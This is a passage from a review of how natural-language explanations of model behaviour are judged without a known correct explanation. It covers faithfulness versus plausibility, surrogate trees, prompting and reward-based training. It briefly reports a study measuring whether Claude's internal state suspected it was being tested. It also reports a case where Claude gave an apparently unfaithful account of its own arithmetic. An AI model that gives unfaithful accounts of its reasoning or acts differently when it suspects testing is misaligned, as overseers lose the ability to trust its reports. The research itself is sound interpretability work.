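# Judging Natural-Language Explanations of Model Behaviour When No Correct Explanation Is Known

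## What a post-hoc explanation is and why there is no correct one to compare it with

A post-hoc explanation of a model's behaviour is an account of one of its outputs, produced after the output by a separate process. For example, a large language model might refuse a loan application or pick a diagnosis, and a second step then generates a paragraph giving the reason. Intrinsic explanations, by contrast, are part of the model itself. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a decision tree, where the branches that lead to a decision also explain it. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong because a separate technique produces it.

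For years, most post-hoc explanations gave each word, pixel or table column in the input a number for how much it mattered. Language models made it easy to produce explanations in prose. Much of the theory of judging explanations was developed for numeric ones, and it applies to prose with few changes.

The target model is the model whose behaviour is being explained, and the explainer is the language model that writes the explanation. There are three kinds of explanation, depending on what information the explainer has.

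In a self-explanation, the target model explains its own output, for example by answering someone who asks why it refused the loan. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) attributes the appeal of self-explanations to their fluent prose, which gives a strong impression of transparency. The paper also counts the reasoning a model writes before it answers as self-explanation. That reasoning can shape the answer, so it differs from a post-hoc explanation.

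An outside explanation comes from another language model that has seen only the target's inputs and outputs. It infers a reason for the target's behaviour from one exchange or many thousands.

An activation description puts a model's internal state into words. As a model processes text, it represents its state at each layer and position as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a language model to turn an activation into sentences by pairing it with a second model that had to reconstruct the numbers from those sentences alone. They used it on an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model's state included a hypothesis that the user's first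 language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not. An activation description covers only the model's state at one moment, so the reader still has to infer why the model produced its output.

### Two explanations of one refusal

In an invented example, a bank feeds loan applications to a language model, which answers "approve" or "refuse". It answers "refuse" for a freelance illustrator whose monthly income over the past year ranged from 1,900 to 4,600 euros, and who spends 41 percent of her income on existing debts. One explainer writes that the main reason was her irregular income, which makes a fixed monthly repayment risky. Another writes that the main reason was her existing debt. Both explanations cite facts from her application, and a loan officer would find either plausible. At most one can be right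 about the main reason, and both could easily be wrong, since perhaps the output depended mainly on her postcode.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what drove the target model's output. The two loan explanations are about equally plausible, but at most one is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two properties and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will act on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

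An explanation can be perfectly faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, describes both extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Asking readers how they would decide the case, then presenting their answer as the model's reason, would give a perfectly plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the model. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may find a diagnosis convincing because of its technical vocabulary, where a doctor would spot the bad reasoning.

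In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But when they traced its internal computation, they found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give the answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. Its explanation was plausible and correct as arithmetic, but apparently unfaithful. This is uncertain because the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts of its own. The researchers could compare Claude's explanation with a better-grounded one, but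 not with one known to be correct.

### Why nobody has the official answer

A reference explanation is one that everyone accepts as correct, so that others can be marked against it. The bank has none for refusing the illustrator's application. The first reason is that its log contains only the application and the word "refuse", not the cause. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also starts its account of the measurement problem with the fact that nobody directly observes the decision process.

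More logs may still not show which explanation is correct. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that put every possible list in the same order by entirely different procedures, so no collection of inputs and outputs can show which procedure each one uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explanation, calls the general problem underspecification, meaning that several explanations account equally well for the same behaviour. At the bank, irregular income and heavy debt may occur together so often that a model using only income and a model using only debt would have produced the same decision on every file so far.

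A model's explanation of its own output can't be assumed to be the correct one. Herrewijnen and colleagues, following an earlier argument by Sarkar, say that a language model writes its self-explanation by the same process as any other text, with no access to information about how it produced the earlier output. This is probably too strong, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite experiments by Lindsey in which models could sometimes report the content of a signal that the experimenter had injected into their activations. A model may therefore sometimes have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. But these experiments don't establish that any particular self-explanation is correct.

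In one sense, the full account does exist. The bank has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and they determine the output exactly, given the application and any random draw the software makes when it picks words. But Camburu (2020) notes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that although one could explain any prediction by writing out the full chain of functions the network applied to the input, a human could do nothing with that explanation.

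Any readable explanation must therefore leave out almost everything. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation is an approximation and by definition loses information, so for some inputs it will not match the model. They think that strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and which inputs. There is also more than one way to choose what to leave out. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, argues that because the model is the only ground truth and an explanation simplifies it, more than one sensible explanation of the same output is highly probable.

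Translating activations into words does not solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to measure how often Claude's internal state reflected a suspicion that it was being tested. They acknowledge that they cannot validate the measurement against ground truth, because a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling a description of an activation "false" even if it says the text is about dogs when the text is a baking recipe. Such a description is unlikely to be true of the computation, but nobody can rule it out.

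### Several right answers, and some that contradict each other

Some of the differences between explanations are harmless, because explanations meant for different people can differ in every sentence and all be right. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the best explanation depends on the concepts its recipient already has and on what they want to do with it. The illustrator wants to know what she could change before she applies again. The engineer wants to know which lines of the file the output depends on, and perhaps which parts of the network. Yang and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car, whose engineers may want a detailed explanation for safety's sake while the driver needs one short enough to take in on the road.

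Camburu gives a harder case, in which the purpose stays the same and the model's workings are fully known. Her four-line program scores the sentiment of a film review. The score is 0.9 if the text contains "very good"; otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice"; otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. The program gives the sentence "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7. Which words were responsible for that score?

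One can answer that "nice" was responsible and "good" was not, because the program found "nice" and stopped looking. One can also answer that both mattered, because without "nice" the program would have used "good" and returned 0.6 instead of 0. Two established families of methods differ in the same way. Methods that look for the smallest set of words sufficient for the output return "nice" alone. Methods based on Shapley values, a formula from game theory that averages each word's contribution over all the combinations in which it could appear, give 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good". Camburu considers both perspectives equally valid and the choice between them subjective. Ignorance of the model's workings is therefore only part of the problem, since there is no single reference explanation even here, where anyone can read the entire mechanism.

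In other cases the candidate explanations contradict each other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to enumerate and test the candidate explanations. They held the purpose and the level of detail fixed, so that differences in either could not account for a disagreement. Many different sub-networks each reproduced the full network's behaviour with zero error. Even for a single sub-network, there were several valid interpretations of what its parts computed. Different algorithms also matched the network's internal states perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on those states.

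These were toy networks, so the result does not show how many rival explanations would fit a large language model, but there is little reason to expect fewer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to the redundancy of large networks. Several pathways can each be sufficient for the same behaviour, which the paper calls overdetermination, so a researcher who finds one pathway has found only one of several causes. Behaviour alone gives too little evidence to choose between explanations, and examining the network's internals can still leave several that pass the tests.

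Ordinary tools disagree too. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a neural network that had classified one patient as diabetic and used four standard methods to score how each input contributed. The patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis according to SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, but in favour of it according to Integrated Gradients. If an explainer had turned these two sets of scores into prose, the patient would have received two fluent paragraphs with opposite advice about her weight.

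### Why a person's explanation cannot serve as the reference

An expert's explanation cannot serve as the correct one, because the expert and the model may have different reasons for the same decision. Suppose a senior loan officer reads the illustrator's file and writes down why she would refuse the loan, and the bank marks the explainers against her text. Her text gives reasons for refusing such a loan, but the model may have used something that no loan officer would think of.

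Camburu recounts a well-known case in which hospital records showed that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had died less often than others, because the hospital had treated them faster and more intensively. A model trained on those records could count asthma as a sign of low risk. A doctor writing a reference explanation would never give that reason, since asthma raises the danger, so an explainer that reported it faithfully would be marked wrong against the doctor's explanation. Harbecke adds that experts can miss predictive features, and that human reasons are a poor guide to superhuman play in games such as Go, where neural networks have outplayed people.

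People also disagree among themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that annotators judging whether a message is hate speech give different labels and reasons depending on their backgrounds and values, and that a single reference explanation reduces several valid views to one. Jacovi and Goldberg think that experts cannot rate the faithfulness of an explainer's text either, even without having to write their own explanation. They argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so experts' ratings measure plausibility instead.

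The phrase "ground truth" covers two different things, which causes much of the confusion. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates them. The first is what makes a label correct in the world, such as the facts about borrowers that bear on whether they repay. The second is what caused the model's output, whether or not it was a sensible basis for a decision. Camburu uses "correctness" for whether an explanation gives a sound argument about the task, and treats it as independent of faithfulness. If the bank's model did rely on the postcode, a faithful explanation should say so, even though that is embarrassing. Lyu and colleagues note that when an explanation looks odd, the model may not reason as people do or the explanation may be unfaithful, and the oddness alone is not enough to tell which.

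Rawal and colleagues show what goes wrong when testers assume a correct explanation anyway. Some tests fix one correct explanation per input, such as the region of a photograph that contains the object. That explanation stays the same for every model, even one that used the background instead of the object. Other tests fix one correct explanation per model. For a linear model with output β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, testers commonly take the coefficients (β₁, β₂) as the correct importances for every input. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.3. Measures that compare only the order and signs of the importances then give the top score to every explanation in which both numbers are positive and the first is larger. Every explanation would get the same score if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, even though the first of these models barely uses the second input and the other weighs the two about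 equally.

### The lack is partial

Explanations can still be tested without a reference explanation. Each rival explanation for the refusal of the illustrator's application has consequences that someone can check. If existing debt was the main reason, the same application with debts at 10 percent of income should have a much better chance of approval, even with her income as irregular as before. The bank can run this changed version, called a counterfactual input, through the model and measure the result.

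*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds a general framework on this idea. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in for the target, and judges it by how well it answers a set of questions about the target. Whoever offers the explanation has to state those questions. Rawal and colleagues have a working instance for tabular data, called AXE, which doesn't require a known correct explanation. It measures how accurately the model's outputs can be recovered from only the inputs that an explanation ranks highest.

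Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019 to replace the missing ground truth with three properties. Generalizability is how well the knowledge in an explanation holds up beyond the cases that produced it. Fidelity is their word for faithfulness. Persuasibility is how useful and comprehensible people find the explanation, and it makes sense only for a given group of users and task. They warn against relying on persuasibility, citing a finding that people's satisfaction with explanations depended largely on their response time and had no clear relation to their accuracy.

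Successful prediction proves less about an explanation than it seems to, because the conflicting explanations that Méloux and colleagues found all reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. One pragmatic response, which they discuss, is to require only that an explanation support prediction or control, not that it be unique. That is reasonable for a bank that wants to forecast its model's refusals. It suits the illustrator less well if she suspects discrimination. An explanation based on debt and one based on postcode might predict equally well on every file that anyone has tried, but her complaint depends entirely on which one is right.

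The fact that an explanation helps people do their jobs is even weaker evidence that it describes how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached any output.

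The other way to handle the lack of a correct explanation is to construct cases in which the experimenter knows the cause. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build artificial data from separable parts, remove one part at a time, and define its true importance as the resulting change in the model's output: g = f(x) − f(x without the part). With language models, researchers can deliberately train in a habit or an aim, called a planted behaviour, and test whether an explainer finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a looser version of this approach to study a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They constructed inputs that ought to look more or less like a test and checked that their measurements rose and fell accordingly.

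A network with random weights is another kind of constructed case. It has learned nothing, so the right explanation of its "reasoning" about sentiment is that it does no such reasoning, yet several respected methods return plausible-looking explanations for such networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a similar case, a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and detected apparent brain activity related to emotion using the standard analysis of the day.

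Even in a constructed case, where the experimenter controls everything, they must decide what "importance" means before there is a correct answer to compare an explanation with. Camburu's four-line program is an example. Removing "nice" from her film review lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.6, so the removal formula gives "nice" 0.1. Removing "good" changes nothing, so "good" gets 0. The Shapley values were 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A planted behaviour leaves less room for this choice, because the experimenter put one particular habit there, but an explainer that finds planted habits may not find those that arose by themselves.

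### What this means for training and scoring

Researchers usually teach a model a task by showing it many inputs paired with correct outputs, but few such pairs exist for explanations of real behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts faithfulness, which depends on the model's internal decision pathways, with tasks that have an external ground truth. One can train an explainer on explanations that people wrote, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that plausibility then dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Correct answers are available in a few narrow cases, and some researchers have trained explainers on questions about a model's activations that can be answered from the text the model was reading at the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it a core limitation that such training covers only cases where someone can obtain the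 correct answer, so the explainer has to generalise to the rest.

The second consequence is that every score is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the missing reference. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compare this to judging a clustering algorithm, which sorts items into groups. Nobody knows the right groups, so the judge relies on internal qualities such as tidiness. They cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, in 41 families. Lyu and colleagues find that studies typically use a single measure of faithfulness and often reach incompatible results. A good score also shows only that an explanation does well on what the proxy measures. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) observes that training an explainer to write text from which activations can be recovered rewards whatever wording helps the recovery,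 and does not directly require the text's claims to have support.

The main proxies for judging explanations in prose are these:

- Researchers measure how closely an explanation resembles one that a person wrote for the same case.
- People, or language models acting as judges, rate how good or convincing an explanation seems.
- In a simulatability test, a predictor, which may be a person or a model, reads the explanation and tries to predict the target model's outputs.
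- An experimenter edits the stated reason in the input and observes whether the output changes.
- Where an explanation rests on a surrogate model, researchers count how often the surrogate and the target give the same output.
- Researchers plant a behaviour in a model and check whether the explainer identifies it.
- For an activation description, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone.
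- An experimenter alters the target model's internal state along the lines of a description and checks whether the output shifts to match.
- As a sanity check, researchers scramble the target model's weights and see whether the explanations change, as they should.

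## Choosing what to show the language model that writes the explanation

Because correct explanations are scarce, a practical way to get explanations in prose is to prompt a language model that already writes well with information about the target model. This requires no training and at most a handful of example explanations. Among the alternatives, fixed sentence templates limit what an explanation can express, and learning from human explanations requires a large collection of them. Developers can also train an explainer on feedback from another model, as in *Translate Policy to Language*. Those who use prompting mainly have to decide what to put in the prompt.

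### Showing only the input and the output

Suppose the bank gives an explainer only the illustrator's application and the model's output, "refuse", and asks for the reason. The explainer can only infer why a lender might refuse such an application, so it will probably cite her irregular income or her debts. It would write much the same about any model that refused her, including one that based its decision on her postcode. Its explanation is faithful only if the model happens to decide as a sensible lender would.

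In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured a similar assumption in how language models judge people. They asked models to predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The correlation for the much smaller Llama 3 8B was 0.57, so a more capable explainer may make the assumption more strongly. Language models also make this assumption when they explain software agents, as shown below.

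Readers are unlikely to catch the mistake, because they make it too. In a second experiment, the models inferred someone's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. An explanation that treats the target model as a sensible decision-maker will therefore seem plausible to most readers.

### Imitating the agent with a decision tree

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tried to correct this by giving the explainer a compact description of how the target model behaves. The target models were agents, programs that act step by step in an environment. The main test was a simulated search-and-rescue task on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer can clear rubble that may hide victims, and a medic can rescue the victims. Both can move to a neighbouring room, and they share what they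 have seen.

The agents followed one of three strategies. Under Rescue, they cleared rubble and saved victims as soon as they found them. Under Search, they explored every room before clearing rubble or saving victims. Under Fixed, they moved in a set pattern and ignored everything around them.

The first step is to fit a decision tree that imitates the agent. The tree is a surrogate model, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action. A tree that learns only from the agent's own runs does badly once a mistake takes it somewhere the agent never went. The researchers therefore used an algorithm called DAgger, which also lets the tree act, collects the situations it gets into, pairs them with the agent's actions, and refits the tree on the larger dataset. The result is the tree

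π̂ = arg min E[L(s, a, π)],

where π ranges over the permitted trees, s is a situation, a is the agent's action in it, and the loss L penalises a tree for choosing differently. This takes more than a log of past behaviour, since someone has to be able to find out what the agent would do in new situations.

The second step is to follow the tree from its first question to the action for the situation being explained. The answers along the way form a path of rules. For an engineer, the path under Search is mostly checks on whether rooms have been explored, while the path under Rescue is checks for rubble.

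Next, a template turns each rule into a short sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble" or "engineer is not in room (1, 2)". One path that the paper prints in full has 32 of these sentences. The tree needs fitting only once per agent, but each explanation needs a new path.

Finally, the path goes into a prompt with four parts:

1. A description of the environment gives the rules and corrects false expectations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had north and south the wrong way round for this grid, for example, and tended to treat rubble as blocking the agents' movement, which it did not.
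2. A note on how to read the path says that it lists the features the agent looked at, and warns that the agent may not be acting optimally.
3. Three worked examples, one for each strategy, show what an explanation should look like.
4. The last part contains the path and the action to explain.

The first three parts stay the same for every explanation, and software fills in the fourth.

A human expert wrote the worked examples without knowing which strategy the agent was following. The examples show the explainer what form an explanation takes, but their content is the expert's inference. In one example that the paper labels as Search, the expert wrote that the engineer is mainly looking for rubble, which would fit that strategy only after the engineer had explored every room.

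The second part of the prompt also overstates what anyone knows. It describes the rules as "directly related to why the agent chose its action", but they are the rules that the tree used. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the work, more cautiously called them rules that the agent "may" have reasoned with.

### One move that fits two strategies

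Zhang and colleagues collected ambiguous cases, in which the agent's goal is clear only from its next move. For example, an engineer who moves east from room (1, 0) could be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. They had GPT-4 explain these cases from three prompts. The first contained the path of rules. The second replaced the path with raw behaviour, which was a sample of situations from the agent's runs and the action it took in each. The third contained only the current situation and action. An expert then marked whether each explanation had identified the agent's strategy.

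| Agent's strategy | Path of rules | Raw behaviour | No behavioural information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue (ambiguous moves) | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search (ambiguous moves) | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Each figure for the ambiguous moves comes from 20 explanations. When the engineer or medic was searching, 18 of the 20 explanations based on a path identified the strategy, and none of those written without a path did. Without a path, GPT-4 described the agents as rescuers whatever they were doing. That description happened to be true in the Rescue row, so the 60 and 70 percent there overstate how well GPT-4 could identify the strategy.

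The path usually showed what kind of thing the agent was looking for, but it was much less help with the exact destination. In the ambiguous Search cases, only 35 percent of the path explanations named the right room.

The path also reduced hallucinations, meaning false statements in the explanations. For the same experiment, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports hallucination rates of 0 to 15 percent with the path, depending on the strategy and situation, and 12 to 60 percent with no behavioural information. Raw behaviour could make hallucination worse: for the Fixed agent, the rate was 57 percent with raw behaviour and 30 percent with no behavioural information. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4 writing more cautiously when it had less information.

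Some of the path's advantage may come from other differences between the prompts. The path was in English sentences, while the other two prompts gave each situation as rows of ones and zeros to save space. One situation took about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in words and 440 in numbers. In the early version of the work, only five examples of raw behaviour fitted into the prompt. Current models accept far more text, so anyone repeating the comparison could show many more examples and write them in words. The path version of the search-and-rescue prompt was also the only one to include a warning that the agent might not act optimally. The experiment doesn't show how much that sentence contributed, and it would be easy to add to any prompt.

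### How the researchers marked explanations without references

No dataset of good explanations of agent behaviour existed, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' strategies by hand. A hand-written strategy has an explicit goal at every step, and software can turn that goal into a reference explanation. They did this for search and rescue, the arcade game Pacman, and BabyAI, a grid world where the agent must reach a red ball among other objects.

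They then had GPT-4o rank the explanations from the three prompts. For each action, GPT-4o received the three explanations in random order, the reference explanation and one criterion, such as correctness or whether the explanation identified the agent's goal. They did this for explanations by four language models, with 100 samples in each condition. The path explanations ranked first most often in nearly every comparison, and changing the prompt format made little difference.

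Pacman was an exception for GPT-4. Its path explanations came first for correctness 32 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for explanations written without behavioural information. All three Pacman prompts included the warning about suboptimal play, which is another reason to suspect that the warning matters. The correctness criterion was also lenient, since it allowed any addition that didn't contradict the reference.

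The expert's marking was slower but more exact. The expert scored 20 GPT-4 explanations in each condition, marking the strategy, the type of goal and the specific goal separately, and could check the specific goal against the agent's later moves. For example, if an explanation gave the engineer's goal as clearing the rubble in room (0, 4), but the engineer went to clear room (1, 1) instead, the explanation had the right type of goal but the wrong specific goal.

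Hand-written strategies make explanations easier to mark, but they probably also make the method look better, because a decision tree can generally copy a program built from a few explicit rules. The method is intended for neural networks, whose behaviour may not reduce to rules about rubble and unexplored rooms, so these tests provide little evidence of how well it would explain a network's behaviour.

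### Whether the explanations helped people

Zhang and colleagues also ran a study with 29 people, most of them students. They watched animations of the search-and-rescue agents without knowing each agent's strategy. In one task, they guessed an agent's next move, read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false, and guessed again. The explanation came from the path prompt, the raw-behaviour prompt, a template that listed the path's rules, or a human expert.

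Participants predicted the next move significantly better with the path explanations than with raw-behaviour explanations, the template or no explanation. The size of the benefit is unclear because the main text and the appendix attach the paper's three odds ratios for a correct guess (14.15, 18.14 and 4.01) to different comparisons. The path explanations did not differ significantly from the expert's, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the result is based on only 16 pairs of guesses in which one explanation led to the right answer and the other didn't.

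In the other task, participants compared two explanations and said which was more helpful. They clearly preferred the path explanations to the template, and the expert's explanations to the path explanations. They had no significant preference between the path and raw-behaviour explanations, even though the path explanations had led to better predictions. In interviews, some said that a raw-behaviour explanation did not match the agent's strategy but still rated it at least as highly, because it could have been true of another agent. An earlier study of 40 people in *Understanding Your Agent* did find a preference for the path explanations.

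The participants couldn't reliably spot hallucinations. Whether they marked an explanation as containing false statements was not significantly related to whether it did. In the earlier study, half of the raw-behaviour explanations contained a hallucination, but this didn't significantly affect which explanations people preferred.

In a small follow-up in *Understanding Your Agent*, 10 people questioned the explainer in a chat window. Like GPT-4, they often expected the agents to rescue victims at once, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people and language models interpret others' choices similarly. They found the chat helpful when an agent explored first, but not when it did what they expected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent hallucinations at the source, because they can't count on users to notice them.

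### What the surrogate costs

The accuracy of an explanation based on the tree depends on how closely the tree matches the agent. Across 5,000 test runs, the trees chose the same action as the agent 83 to 100 percent of the time in search and rescue, 78 percent in Pacman and 75 percent in BabyAI. *Understanding Your Agent* attributes some of the errors to the tree's lack of memory, which reduced accuracy most for agents that explored first.

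The system gives no explanation when the tree and the agent choose different actions. This avoids justifying an action with rules that lead to a different one, but it leaves about a quarter of the moves in BabyAI unexplained. These may well be the unusual moves that a user most wants to understand.

Even when the tree and the agent choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons, just as the debt-only and income-only models would have made the same decisions at the bank.

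The path can also mislead by leaving facts out. In a conversation printed in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, a user asks why a medic ignored a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 replies that either the observation missed the victim or the medic did not consider it, perhaps because of a flaw in its decision-making. But the path shows only that the tree didn't need to test for a victim there. At the bank, a tree might leave out the postcode because another column predicts the same refusals, and the explainer could then tell the illustrator that her postcode played no part.

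Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, as when people explain what a pet is doing to plan their own actions.

The method also needs structured inputs with named features. A loan application form already has these, but another system would first have to extract them from a photograph. The researchers expect the method to work better for high-level actions, such as a robot going to the kitchen, than for a series of velocity commands. The explainer needs enough knowledge of the subject to interpret the rules.

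A path covers only the current action. When a Rescue agent was one step from its goal, the path gave little information about what would come next, and GPT-4 predicted the following action only 40 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent from raw behaviour. The trade-off between identifying the strategy and predicting the next move was clearest for the Fixed agent. GPT-4 identified that agent's strategy in 80 percent of cases from the path but only 5 percent from raw behaviour. It predicted 40 percent of the next moves from the path and 65 percent from raw behaviour, where it could tell that the agent kept moving north and south. The researchers suggest adding the current observation to the path prompt.

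### Matching the content to the question

When the model being explained scores tabular data, as a credit model does, the prompt usually contains numeric importance scores. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models each person's three most important features according to SHAP, that person's details, and the typical values among accepted people. The language models used these to explain rejections and other adverse decisions in lending, education and employment. A practical advantage of providing scores is that a program can compare them with what the explanation says about each feature.

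Certain values in a person's details still led the language models to make plausible but false statements. When the prompt disclosed sex, age or another protected attribute that the scoring model had not used, the explanations for some groups covered less or took a more negative tone. Withholding these attributes mostly removed the differences. A bank writing to the illustrator has good reason to leave out facts that its model never received.

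Comparing the text with the scores misses some problems. *How good is my story?* (2024) notes that such texts also contain assumptions about why a feature matters, which can't be checked against a table of scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to evaluate and rewrite each text, which should reduce mismatches with the table. The table itself can still be wrong about the model, as in the diabetes example, where two scoring methods gave different results for the effect of body mass index.

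Raw behaviour is more useful for describing an agent's general habits than for explaining one action. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) put 50 complete runs of an agent into words and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise them. According to one summary, the agent turned towards the nearest key or door once it had identified one. The summaries agreed substantially with those of six experts. People who read GPT-4 Turbo's summaries identified agents at least as well as people who watched selected video clips.

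Raw behaviour can also help explain a failure, since the relevant events are often in the last few steps. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the last 50 steps before a simulated lunar lander failed. Adding the full documentation of the environment lowered GPT-5's overall scores for the explanations, mostly because they became wordier and followed instructions less well. The researchers then removed the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing the lander. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct, but those by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, which suggests that these two models had relied partly on what they remembered about the game.

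An explainer also has to understand the environment it is writing about. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested language models on seven small environments where software could compute the exact answers to questions such as which action was best. Qwen3.5 passed 85 percent of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70 percent, and Gemma 3 1B passed 43 percent, below the 51 percent for random answers. A model that fails these tests is a poor choice of explainer, but passing them is not enough, because they concern what an ideal agent would do and the target may act differently.

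For "what if" questions, the best thing to show the language model is often the result of a simulation. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that can, for example, set a pump's voltage to 2.5 for a while, return control to the agent, and compare the outcome with what actually happened. If the user asks what a different strategy would have done, a language model has to write code for that strategy, and the code may not do what the user meant.

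The table compares these options. It leaves out the target model's activations, which call for an explainer that can read them.

| Prompt content | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output only | A first guess, when nothing else is available | The explainer describes what a sensible agent would do |
| Sample of raw behaviour | General habits, repeated patterns and the events before a failure | A small sample may not correct the explainer's assumptions |
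| Path from a surrogate tree | The strategy behind one action, given structured inputs | The tree may have different reasons, and the path says little about the next action |
| Feature importance scores | One decision by a model that uses tabular data | The explainer adds reasons that the scores do not support |
| Simulated alternatives | "What if" questions about an agent that someone can run again | The simulation may not match the question |

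## Training an explainer without reference explanations

Prompting relies on what the explainer can already do, whereas training can improve it but requires a way to score each explanation without a reference. Researchers have used two main methods. One scores an explanation by whether a reader can use it to work out what the target model decided. The other uses an experiment on the target model, such as removing part of the input and recording whether the output changes. Explainers that describe activations can also be trained on how well a second model rebuilds the activation from the description.

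### Rewarding explanations that reveal the decision

*Translate Policy to Language* develops the reader approach in detail. The explainer, usually a version of Llama 3.1 8B, receives the situation but not the target's decision, and is prompted to give the reasoning behind that decision. A second language model, the reader, then receives the situation and the explanation and assigns a probability to each possible decision. The reward increases with the probability the reader assigns to the target's actual decision. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the explainer to write highly rewarded explanations more often.

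Each sentence earns its own reward, which is the change it makes to the probability of the true decision:

r_k = p_k − p_(k−1),

where p_k is the reader's probability after the first k sentences. Suppose the explainer writes three sentences about the illustrator, and the reader gives "refuse" a probability of 0.50 before reading any of them.

| Sentence | Probability of "refuse" afterwards | Reward |
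|---|---|---|
| Her monthly income ranged from 1,900 to 4,600 euros. | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| She works as an illustrator. | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| Debts already take 41 percent of her income. | 0.88 | +0.25 |

The three rewards add up to 0.38, the total rise in probability. The explainer gets a further reward of 1 at the end if the reader's prediction is correct.

The example also shows why the explainer must not see the decision. If it did, it could open with "The model refused the loan", which might raise the probability to 0.99. No later sentence could then receive a reward above 0.01, whatever reason it gave.

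### Smoothing noisy rewards with a flow model

The readers were three small language models, which are prone to misreading. In one legal question, a customer slipped on an egg roll that had been on a restaurant floor for a long time. The explanation pointed out how long it had been there, the fact that settled the case, but one reader still gave 93 percent probability to an answer that didn't mention it. Training on that reward would have discouraged a good explanation.

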